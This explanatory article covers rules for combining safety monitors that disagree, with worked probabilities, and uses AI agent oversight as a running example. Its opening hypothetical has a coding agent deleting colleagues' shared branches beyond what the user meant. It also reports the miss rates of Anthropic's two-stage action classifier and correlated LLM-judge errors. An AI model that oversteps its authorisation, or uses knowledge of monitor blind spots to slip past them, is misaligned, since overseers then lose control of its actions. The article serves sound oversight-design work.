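# Combining safety monitors that disagree, and the cost of waiting for them to agree

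## How any-alarm, majority and unanimity rules trade missed hazards for false alarms

A safety monitor is anything that checks whether a case looks hazardous, such as a sensor, a classifier, an AI model or a person. Engineers, doctors and AI developers often use several monitors to watch for the same hazard, because any one of them can miss it. The monitors will sometimes disagree, and there is rarely time to debate which is right while the hazard unfolds. Whoever builds the system therefore has to decide beforehand how many monitors must raise an alarm before the system acts.

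*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the checks around its coding agent, describes a case in which a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. The user may have wanted that, or may have meant only the copies on their own machine, in which case colleagues are about to lose work.

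Suppose three monitors check the command before it runs. A filter for destructive commands raises an alarm. A language model compares the command with the request, finds that the user asked for a cleanup, and raises no alarm. A person glances at the command and raises none either. Should the command run?

Under the any-alarm rule the command should not run, because the system alarms as soon as one monitor does. Under the majority rule the system alarms only when more than half of the monitors do, and under the unanimity rule only when all of them do, so the command runs under both. All three are cases of the k-of-n rule, under which the system alarms when at least k of its n monitors do. Electrical engineers call the any-alarm rule OR and the unanimity rule AND. In medicine they are called "believe the positive" and "believe the negative", according to *A review of methods for the analysis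 of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024). Definitions of "majority" differ when the number of monitors is even. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) and *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks with Imperfect Sensing and Communication* (2015) set the threshold at half of the sensors, so two alarms out of four are enough. Fanshawe and colleagues require more than half, which means three out of four.

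Two other arrangements reserve extra checking for the harder cases. In arbitration, a further judge decides the cases on which the first monitors disagree. In a cascade, a lightweight monitor checks every case, and a more resource-intensive one checks only those that the first marks as doubtful. Both take time, and so does waiting for a second or third alarm. The confirmation delay is the time between the first alarm and the moment the rule allows action.

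### Three monitors with the same error rates

A miss is a real hazard for which no alarm comes in time to help, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no hazard. A monitor's detection rate is the share of real hazards that raise an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. In this example, each of three monitors has a detection rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Their errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether a case is hazardous, one monitor's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

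Under the any-alarm rule, the system misses a hazard only when all three monitors miss it, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so its detection rate is 0.992. But it raises no alarm on a harmless case only when none of the three monitors does, with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so the false alarm rate rises from 0.05 for a single monitor to 0.143.

Requiring unanimity reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. All three monitors catch a hazard with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the system misses almost half the hazards. All three raise a false alarm together with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 harmless cases.

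For the majority rule, count the ways to get at least two alarms. A particular pair of monitors detects the hazard while the remaining one misses it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. There are three such pairs, and adding the 0.512 for all three together gives 0.896. The same sum for harmless cases gives 0.00725. In general, if each of n monitors alarms with probability p, at least k of them alarm with probability

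Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j monitors out of n. Putting in the detection rate for p gives the system's detection rate, and likewise for false alarms.

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the corresponding formulas for medical tests with different error rates. They show that an any-alarm rule detects at least as much as the most sensitive single test, but raises false alarms at least as often as the test most prone to them. A unanimity rule detects no more than the least sensitive test and raises false alarms no more often than the test least prone to them.

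The majority rule beats a single monitor on both missed hazards and false alarms here, but that advantage depends on each monitor catching more than half of the hazards. Böttcher and colleagues cite rapid antigen tests for the coronavirus that detected as few as 34.3% of infections in people with symptoms. Three independent tests of that quality would find about 27% of infections under the majority rule, fewer than one test alone, and about 72% under the any-alarm rule. Counting verdicts also gives good and poor monitors equal weight. A rule based on the likelihood ratio avoids this (the ratio is how many times more probable a set of verdicts is if the hazard is real than if it is not).

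### What rare hazards do to the alarms

How much a false alarm rate of 0.143 matters depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are hazards. Suppose the three monitors check 100,000 cases, of which 100 are hazards and 99,900 are harmless.

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
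| One monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.05 | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Any-alarm | 0.992 | 0.143 | about 99 | about 1 | about 14,250 | 0.7% |
| Majority | 0.896 | 0.00725 | about 90 | about 10 | about 724 | 11% |
| Unanimity | 0.512 | 0.000125 | about 51 | about 49 | about 12 | 80% |

The any-alarm rule catches nearly every hazard, but more than 99% of its alarms are false. If a person takes one minute to check each alarm, the any-alarm rule creates about 239 hours of work, the majority rule about 14 hours, and the unanimity rule just over one hour.

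The choice between the rules depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept to catch one more hazard. Moving from unanimity to majority catches about 38 more hazards and adds some 712 false alarms, or roughly 19 for each extra hazard. Moving from majority to any-alarm catches fewer than ten more hazards and adds some 13,500 false alarms, or roughly 1,400 for each. Majority is the better rule here for an operator who would accept 100 false alarms to stop one more hazard. If a miss means losing a production database and a false alarm takes up only a few seconds, even 1,400 may be acceptable.

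If one case in ten had been a hazard, 44% of the any-alarm rule's alarms would have been real, with the same monitors. Ignoring this dependence on how common hazards are is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson argued that because intrusions are rare among the events such software examines, the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does.

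### Arbitration and cascades in the same example

If two of the monitors check all 100,000 cases and the third arbitrates when they disagree, the outcome is the same as under the majority rule, because any two matching verdicts decide a case. The detection rate is again 0.896 and the false alarm rate 0.00725, but the third monitor examines only about 9,500 cases. Arbitration improves on a plain majority only if the arbitrator is better than the monitors it overrules, and the effort saved can go toward using a better one.

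Unanimity saves more checks when the monitors run one after another and checking stops at the first that raises no alarm. The first monitor checks 100,000 cases and passes on the 5,075 it flags, of which about 314 reach the last monitor. This takes about 105,400 checks instead of 300,000 and gives the same verdicts. Böttcher and colleagues give the general formula for two tests, and add that slow laboratory tests may still be better run side by side to avoid the wait between them. The any-alarm rule saves few checks when the monitors run in sequence, because checking can stop only at an alarm and most cases raise none, so about 285,000 checks remain.

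Anthropic used a cascade of this sort to check its coding agent's actions. A language model, instructed to err toward blocking, first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict on each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. If it flags the action, the same model reasons about it at length, and the system blocks the action only if this second check confirms the flag. On 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the second check cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but an increase is expected when two monitors must agree before an action is blocked.

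The size of the gain is more surprising. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer defences, derives the usual rule that if two stages err independently, their detection rates multiply and so do their false alarm rates. It then warns that two prompts to the same model amount to "one detector with extra latency". Anthropic's stages share a model and an input and differ only in the final instruction, yet the second, longer stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. Both stages may well still miss some of the same hazards, but the survey's warning is too sweeping for a second stage that has room to reason.

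Designers can let the first stage raise more false alarms because a second stage can correct them, but no later stage can recover a hazard that the first one misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a two-stage system for exchanges with a language model about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, in which about 10% of traffic reaches the second classifier, which uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds. A probe, which is a small classifier that uses little compute, settles the cases with clearly low or clearly high scores, and a prompted language model examines those in between. This is not a unanimity rule, because a strong alarm from the probe stands without confirmation.

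### When monitors approve instead of raising alarms

Many checks on AI agents count approvals, so an action goes ahead only once enough monitors have approved it. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) calls such a rule "safe" if it lets no bad action through and "live" if it holds up no good one. Requiring unanimous approval is the same as using the any-alarm rule, because one objection stops the action. Zanolini describes requiring every layer to pass as "as safe as possible and as little live". With the three monitors above, this rule would let through about one hazardous action in 100 and hold up some 14,250 harmless ones.

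If an action needs m approvals from n monitors, it is blocked exactly when at least n − m + 1 of them object. With three monitors, one alarm blocks the action if all three must approve, and two alarms block it if two must approve. For any odd number of monitors, a majority rule is therefore the same whether it counts approvals or alarms. If one approval is enough, only a unanimous alarm can stop the action, and about 49 of the 100 hazards get through.

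The names of these rules are easy to confuse. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) uses "unanimity" to mean unanimous acceptance, so a single veto means rejection, which is an any-alarm rule. The same ambiguity arises in industrial shutdown systems. Istec's *Explained*, a guide to devices that stop overspeeding machines, includes a diagram that labels one circuit "one out of two" for safety and "two out of two" for keeping the machine running. According to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, a shutdown that either of two contacts can trigger is safer, one that needs both causes fewer false shutdowns, and two out of three is common in practice.

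A rule that counts alarms can be equivalent to one that counts approvals, but only while every monitor responds. A crashed monitor sends neither an alarm nor an approval. The first rule treats this as a pass and the second as an objection, so the two can reach opposite decisions.

### Dependence, time and people

The figures in the table assume that the monitors are independent. If they aren't, unanimity's false alarms can rise far more than the any-alarm rule's. For two tests, *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits that hold however the tests depend on each other. The any-alarm rule's false alarm rate never exceeds the sum of the two tests' false alarm rates, and unanimity's detection rate never falls below the sum of their detection rates minus one. The same reasoning caps the any-alarm rule's false alarm rate for the three monitors at 0.15,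 so the calculated 0.143 is close to the worst case. Unanimity produces 12 false alarms if the monitors are independent, but 4,995 if they always raise their false alarms together, which is an extreme form of correlated failure (several monitors going wrong together because they share a cause).

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Send Probabilities, Not Answers*, measured how shared errors affect larger teams of monitors. They tested object finding rather than hazard detection, using image-reading models, one per camera, that answered whether an object was anywhere in a room. A single camera's model wrongly answered yes for 7.0% of absent objects. When the team accepted any yes, it was right about 79.9% of absent objects with four cameras and 46.6% with 32. If the errors had been independent, the figure for 32 cameras would have been about 10%, so shared errors slowed the decline but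 did not stop it. Requiring agreement could make the team miss objects that were visible to only one camera. With 16 cameras, a k-of-n rule with k fitted to the data found 52.2% of those objects. The three-monitor example leaves out this problem because it gives every monitor an equal chance of detecting every hazard.

The table also doesn't account for time. If a majority forms only after the branches are gone, the formula counts a detection even though the monitors agreed too late to save them. If the system holds the command while the monitors finish, the user has to wait; if the command runs meanwhile, the branches may be lost. Some monitoring happens too late to block anything. OpenAI reviews its coding agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). *Intrusion-Detection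 Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly when intruders are rare, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

Human reviewers also don't detect hazards at a fixed rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the company's automated check blocked 937. Both stopped 137, so an any-alarm rule over the pair would have stopped 943 and a unanimity rule only 137. The testers were not guarding their own code, which may have made them careless, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false alarm rate for the pair. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous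 commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who faces the any-alarm rule's 14,350 alarms may likewise develop alarm fatigue, responding slowly or not at all after too many false alarms, and catch fewer of the 99 real hazards among them than the table suggests.

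## The theory of combining verdicts given at one moment

Three monitors can produce eight patterns of verdicts, from no alarms to three. A rule for combining them specifies which patterns make the system raise an alarm, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, including any-alarm, majority and unanimity. We can use detection theory to find the best rule if we know how often each monitor errs, how common the hazard is, and how bad a false alarm and a missed hazard each are.

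### The likelihood ratio and its threshold

Once every monitor has reported on a case, the system must either raise an alarm or stay silent. If correct decisions incur no loss, the expected loss from raising an alarm is the loss from a false alarm times the probability that the case is harmless. The expected loss from staying silent is the loss from a miss times the probability that the case is a hazard. The system should raise an alarm whenever staying silent has the higher expected loss.

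The verdicts change those probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a hazard after the verdicts are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the verdicts. Putting this into the comparison of costs gives the rule. The system should alarm when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × chance of no hazard) / (cost of a miss × chance of a hazard),

where the two chances come from the base rate.

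When monitors err independently, the likelihood ratio of a pattern of verdicts is the product of one ratio per monitor. A monitor with detection rate d and false alarm rate f contributes d/f if it alarms and (1 − d)/(1 − f) if it stays silent. Chair and Varshney (1986) worked out this rule in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* for sensors that send a central station their verdicts instead of their raw measurements.

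The three monitors from the earlier example each have a detection rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and one case in 1,000 is a hazard. Each alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a hazard by 16, and each silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21.

| Alarms out of three | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a hazard | Alarm if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0093 | about 1 in 107,000 | about 107,000 false alarms |
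| 1 | 0.71 | about 1 in 1,400 | about 1,400 false alarms |
| 2 | 54 | 5% | about 18 false alarms |
| 3 | 4,096 | 80% | about a quarter of a false alarm |

The right rule depends on how many false alarms the operator considers as bad as one miss. Unanimity is right below about 18, unless a miss matters so little that no alarm is worth raising. Majority is right between about 18 and 1,400, and the any-alarm rule is right between about 1,400 and 107,000. Above 107,000, the system should treat every case as a hazard without consulting the monitors.

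When one monitor raises an alarm and two stay silent, a hazard is less likely than it was before any of them checked. The alarm multiplies the odds by 16, but each silence divides them by 4.75, or by about 23 for the two together. Acting on a lone alarm can still be right when a miss would do great harm, but the justification is then the harm, not the strength of the evidence. If each monitor caught only half of the hazards, the silences would be much weaker evidence, and a lone alarm would raise the odds almost threefold.

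A silent monitor also differs from one that gives no verdict. A crashed monitor contributes a likelihood ratio of 1 if it crashes as often on hazards as on harmless cases. If two monitors are down and the third alarms, the odds of a hazard rise sixteenfold, and the alarm is worth acting on if a miss is more than about 62 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule that only counts alarms treats this case the same as the one with two silent monitors.

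Each threshold in the table is 76 times the next, so an operator who can say only that a miss is between 20 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm knows enough to choose the majority rule. Better monitors would move the thresholds further apart.

### A limit on false alarms instead of a price

Some operators cannot say how much harm a miss does but know how many false alarms their staff can handle. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no rule that keeps the false alarm rate within a chosen limit detects more hazards than one that adds patterns in descending order of likelihood ratio until it reaches the limit. This order works because a pattern's likelihood ratio measures the detections gained per unit of false alarms. If the next pattern fits only in part, the system alarms on a random share of the cases that show it.

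Suppose the false alarm rate can be at most 0.05, the rate of one monitor alone. The majority rule has a false alarm rate of 0.00725. Exactly one monitor alarms on 13.5% of harmless cases, so we can also flag just under a third of the cases where only one monitor alarms and stay within the limit. This raises the detection rate from 0.896 to 0.926, compared with 0.80 for one monitor alone at the same false alarm rate.

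Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) proved in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* that three or more identical, independent monitors can always be combined to detect more hazards than one monitor at the same false alarm rate, if each catches more than half of the hazards and flags fewer than half of the harmless cases. With only two such monitors, the best combination has exactly the same detection rate as one monitor at that false alarm rate.

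A second monitor may still be worth having at some other false alarm rate. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared using one detector of computer break-ins with using two. They assumed that a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, and took their base rate from a simulated Air Force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. A single detector that caught 72% of intrusions had an expected loss per session equivalent to about 0.009 false alarms. Two independent copies under the any-alarm rule reduced that to below 0.003. If intrusions had been rarer than about one in four million sessions, the unanimity rule would have been better.

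Ulvila and Gaffney also paired that detector with a worse one. When intrusions were rarest, the best rule again required both alarms. Between about 0.2 and 3.7 intrusions per million sessions, the best rule was to follow the better detector and ignore the other. When intrusions were more common than that, either alarm was enough. The rule for the middle range can't be applied by counting alarms, because it depends on which detector raised the alarm.

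### The weighted vote

Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum, and the rule into a weighted vote. A monitor adds log(d/f) to the total if it alarms and log((1 − d)/(1 − f)), which is negative for any useful monitor, if it stays silent. The system alarms when the total exceeds the logarithm of the cost threshold. Designers can also move the base rate from the threshold to the total, where it becomes a constant added to the votes. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) uses that form to combine four verdicts about a phone's user, based on writing style, apps, browsing and location.

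Suppose one monitor has a detection rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, while two weaker monitors each have rates of 0.60 and 0.10. An alarm from the good monitor adds 4.55 to the natural log of the likelihood ratio, and no alarm subtracts 2.99. For each weak monitor, an alarm adds 1.79 and no alarm subtracts 0.81. If only the good monitor raises an alarm, the total is 2.93, a likelihood ratio of about 19. If only the two weak monitors do, the total is 0.60, a ratio of about 1.8. The majority rule would ignore the first pattern and act on the second, even though the first is stronger evidence.

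When the monitors are identical, every alarm carries the same weight, and as Thomopoulos and colleagues showed, the best rule reduces to k-of-n. The system alarms when the number of alarms exceeds

[log t + n log((1 − f)/(1 − d))] / log[d(1 − f)/(f(1 − d))],

where t is the cost threshold. In the running example, with a miss worth 100 false alarms, this comes to 1.6, so two alarms are enough.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is optimal for AI agents that answer questions, if all of them are equally accurate. The proof treats every wrong answer as equally bad. For hazard monitors, missed hazards and false alarms are rarely equally bad, and hazards are rarely as common as harmless cases. The best k, the number of n identical monitors that must raise an alarm, can therefore be anything from one to n.

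When an expert's error rate is the same whichever answer is correct, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the expert's weight depends only on how often they are right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that an expert who is right with probability p should get a vote with weight log(p/(1 − p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time should therefore outvote five independent experts who are each right 60% of the time, but not six.

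The weighted vote is the best way to combine the verdicts, but combining the monitors' raw observations can give better results. Thomopoulos and colleagues considered four sensors, each with a detection rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Requiring at least two alarms gave a detection rate of 0.9995 and a false alarm rate of 0.014, while combining the raw measurements gave 0.9998 and 0.001. Most of this difference disappears if each sensor reports its confidence along with its verdict.

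Chair and Varshney also treated the monitors as fixed. A designer who can adjust them faces a harder problem, because the best sensitivity for each monitor depends on the rule that combines them, and the best rule depends on the sensitivities. In *On the Design and Optimization of Distributed Signal Detection and Parameter Estimation*, Hoballah and Varshney (1987) derived the conditions that a joint solution must satisfy, but noted earlier work suggesting that the true optimum may be too hard to compute. When a poor radio link can garble verdicts, the designer has to use the error rates of the verdicts as received, according to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026).

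### When two silences are worse than one alarm

The likelihood ratio ranks the patterns correctly even when the verdicts are not independent, but it is then no longer a product of separate ratios, and the ranking can look strange. Gu, Cárdenas and Lee proposed ranking the verdicts of intrusion detectors this way in *Principled reasoning and practical applications of alert fusion in intrusion detection systems* (2008), and found that it outperformed the usual voting rules on network traffic.

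In a two-detector example from Gu and colleagues, the likelihood ratio is 5 when both detectors alarm, 2 when neither does, 2/5 when only the second does, and 1/3 when only the first does. Silence from both is therefore more suspicious than an alarm from only one. This could happen if ordinary traffic usually trips one detector or the other, while some attacks disable both.

The following made-up counts produce exactly these ratios.

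| Pattern | Of 100 attacks | Of 100 harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarm | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Neither alarms | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Only the second alarms | 20 | 50 | 2/5 |
| Only the first alarms | 10 | 30 | 1/3 |

Each detector alone is better than chance. The first catches 60 attacks and flags 40 harmless sessions, and the second catches 70 and flags 60. The AND rule catches 50 attacks with 10 false alarms. Also flagging the sessions on which both detectors are silent brings this to 70 attacks and 20 false alarms, which is better than the first detector on both counts. Also flagging those on which only the second detector alarms raises the totals to 90 attacks and 70 false alarms. The OR rule is worse than this last rule on both counts, with 80 attacks caught and 90 false alarms.

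Engineers plot each rule's detection rate against its false alarm rate. The best curve consists of the rules that no other rule or random mixture of rules beats. Here the AND rule is on that curve but the OR rule is not. Two detectors allow 16 possible rules, but Gu and colleagues show that in general only 2ⁿ + 1 rules for n detectors lie at the corners of the curve. Here there are five: never alarm, always alarm, and the three obtained by admitting the patterns one at a time.

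Independent detectors cannot behave like this. If the detectors were independent, the ratio for two alarms times the ratio for two silences would equal the product of the ratios for the two lone alarms. In this example, the first product is 10 and the second is 2/15.

### Monitors that fail together

Even milder dependence would make the figures for the three-monitor example wrong. Suppose each monitor still has an overall false alarm rate of 0.05 and an overall detection rate of 0.80, but 1% of harmless cases trip all three monitors at once, perhaps because they share an unusual feature, and 10% of hazards are undetectable by any of them. Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal either change.

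| Rule | False alarm rate if independent | With 1% shared false alarms | Detection rate if independent | With 10% invisible hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.992 | 0.899 |
| Majority | 0.00725 | 0.0147 | 0.896 | 0.869 |
| Unanimity | 0.000125 | 0.0101 | 0.512 | 0.632 |

Unanimity's false alarm rate rises about eightyfold, so it would flag about 1,000 of the 99,900 harmless cases in the earlier example instead of 12. The any-alarm rule's largest loss is in detection. It misses about 10% of hazards instead of 0.8%, and adding monitors with the same blind spot cannot raise its detection rate above 90%.

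Dependence also reduces the kind of error each rule is most prone to. The any-alarm rule raises fewer false alarms because more of the monitors' false alarms coincide, and unanimity catches more hazards because more of their misses coincide. Dependence therefore hurts each rule most on the errors the designer chose it to prevent.

The shared false alarms also change the ranking of the patterns. If the misses remain independent, the likelihood ratio of three alarms falls from 4,096 to 51. The ratio of exactly two alarms rises from 54 to 83, because fewer harmless cases now set off exactly two monitors. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 15 false alarms should then act on two alarms and ignore three.

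How strong dependence is among AI models became clearer when Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions to nine language models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and converted the correlation between the models' errors into an effective number of votes:

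effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of models and r the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. As the number of models grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so no number of similarly correlated models would be worth more than about 2.6 votes.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. The majority answer was right on 72.0% of all questions, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. The best single model beat the majority on two other sets of questions.

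These questions were chosen partly because people disagree about them, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli tested this by comparing questions with similar levels of human disagreement. That disagreement accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall from independent voting, or 13.5% when the questions were grouped more finely, so most of the dependence seems to come from the models. However, the task was not hazard detection, and the effective number of votes doesn't separate shared misses from shared false alarms, which matters when choosing between unanimity and any-alarm.

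Kohli concludes that no weighting can make up for correlated votes, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. Kohli tested weighting the models by accuracy and a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates. These closed at most 11% of the gap, but neither models the dependence between judges. Kohli cites another method that does model it, which cut aggregation errors by up to 25%. Gu and colleagues' two detectors also show that a rule can benefit from dependence once the designer knows its form.

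*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to dependent verdicts. The two rules are the same when all the correlations are zero. The extended rule is hard to learn because it needs the correlations between every pair of monitors, every group of three and so on, separately for hazards and for harmless cases. That makes eight correlations for three monitors and 1,004 for nine. A designer could instead list which monitors fail together and build the rule around that list, as Zanolini does for AI monitors that approve actions.

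### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for industrial plants describe dependence with a single number. They worry most about a monitor that breaks unnoticed, because it will stay silent during any hazard that occurs before the next test reveals the fault. If these hidden failures occur at rate λ and the time between tests is τ, the probability that a monitor is broken grows from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one, so it averages about λτ/2.

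A 1-of-2 system (an any-alarm rule for two monitors) fails only when both monitors are broken. If they fail independently, the probability that both are broken grows with the square of the time since the last test and averages (λτ)²/3. A 2-of-3 system (a majority rule) fails when any two of its monitors are broken. Three monitors form three pairs, so the average probability of failure is three times as high, or (λτ)².

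The beta-factor model then assumes that a fraction β of each monitor's failures come from a cause that breaks all of the monitors together. The remaining failures are independent. The average probability that the system fails when a hazard occurs becomes

1-of-2: ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

2-of-3: ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2.

Because λτ is small, its square is much smaller, so the second term soon dominates. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives the example of a 2-of-3 system with one hidden failure per million hours, a yearly test and a β of 10%, where common causes account for about 87% of the probability of failure. The same inputs give the following figures for the other arrangements.

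| Arrangement | Chance of failure if independent | Chance of failure with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1 in 228 | 1 in 228 |
| 1-of-2 | about 1 in 39,000 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 2-of-3 | about 1 in 13,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

If failures are independent, a 1-of-2 system is three times as reliable as a 2-of-3 system. Common causes reduce that advantage to about 9%, so a designer can choose between the two mainly by how many false shutdowns each produces. According to exida, an industrial safety company, a higher β (the fraction of failures that share a cause) makes a 1-of-2 system miss more hazards but shut down needlessly less often. The effects are reversed in a 2-of-2 system, where both monitors must alarm.

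Field data suggest that designers have underestimated β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They proposed values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The value rose from 7% to 15% for gas detectors and from 6% to 15% for instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature or flow. The second increase would more than double the failure probability of the 2-of-3 system above.

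The estimates rest on few failures. Gas detectors had 74 dangerous hidden failures across all six installations, and 20 of these involved a common cause. Some installations had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. A single β also cannot describe a cause that breaks only some monitors, so Hauge and colleagues describe correction factors for systems with more than two monitors.

Their report also explains how such failures arise. A root cause, such as a calibration mistake, becomes a common-cause failure only if something couples the monitors, such as one technician calibrating every level sensor on a tank. In one incident, several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. Investigators found that the valves shared a hydraulic unit and that a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Designers can remove the root cause or weaken the coupling by moving the instruments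 apart or using instruments that work on different physical principles.

### Costs, error rates and dependence in practice

The theory gives the best rule only after someone supplies its inputs, and the cost of a miss is often the least certain of these. Ulvila and Gaffney's cost of a false alarm includes the responder's time and the slower service users get during an investigation. A missed intrusion into a critical system could lead to a power cut or a missile launch. Companies rarely share cost figures, and Ulvila and Gaffney advise each organisation to work out its own instead of relying on industry surveys. The formula also assumes that every false alarm costs the same, which isn't true when reviewers have alarm fatigue.

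Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only restrictive assumption in their version of the theory, because the base rate is easy to estimate from data. That is true for common events, but if a hazard has occurred only twice, any estimate of its base rate is little more than a guess. A tenfold error in the base rate moves the threshold as far as a tenfold error in the cost of a miss. The wide bands between the thresholds for identical monitors absorb some of this error, but they depend on the monitors being independent.

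Estimating error rates requires examples of both hazards and harmless cases, and hazards are usually scarce. With only 52 real overreaching actions as examples, the miss rate of Anthropic's two-stage check could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Over that range, the likelihood ratio of an alarm changes by a factor of only about 1.3, because the detection rate lies between 70% and 91%, while the likelihood ratio of a silence changes more than threefold. A small set of known hazards can therefore show fairly well how strong an alarm is as evidence, but leave the strength of a silence uncertain.

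Small samples can also produce absurd weights. The logarithmic formula would give infinite weight to an expert who was right in ten trials out of ten. Berend and Kontorovich analyse less extreme weights for such cases, but they point out that no rule is best for every set of unknown error rates. Many designers just count alarms. According to *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013), this method is popular because it is simple and requires no knowledge of the system.

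*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes estimating the detectors' error rates during operation, without knowing which cases were hazards. The method compares each detector's verdict with the combined verdict of the others, and can ignore combined verdicts that look unreliable. This may work well when errors are independent. But monitors that share a blind spot would all miss the same hazard, and the method would count each miss as correct.

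## The theory of how long to wait for more monitors

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the verdicts received so far. Whether the system should act on them now or wait for more also depends on how quickly evidence builds up and how quickly the hazard does harm.

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this problem. A monitor takes one reading after another. At some unknown moment a hazard begins, and the readings start to follow a different pattern. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after that moment without raising false alarms more often than the operator can accept. Statisticians measure false alarms by the average time between them, because a monitor that runs continuously has no fixed set of harmless cases from which to calculate a false alarm rate.

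### Adding up evidence over time

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the subject to factory quality control. In the 1920s Shewhart proposed judging each measurement on its own and raising an alarm if it fell outside set limits. This method is simple but slow to catch small changes. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method now known as CUSUM (cumulative sum).

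For each new reading, the monitor calculates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive if the reading is more probable with the hazard than without it. It adds this number to a running total and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

new total = max(0, old total + log-likelihood ratio of the new reading).

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

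Suppose readings normally vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a hazard raises their average to 1. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading x is then x − 0.5. In the following made-up run, the hazard begins just before the sixth reading and the threshold is 4.

| Reading number | Reading | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
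| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 (hazard begins) | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | +1.2 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 1.3 | +0.8 | 4.6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth reading after the hazard begins. No single reading is conclusive. A monitor that judged each reading alone could catch the highest one, 2.1, only by also flagging about one harmless reading in 56.

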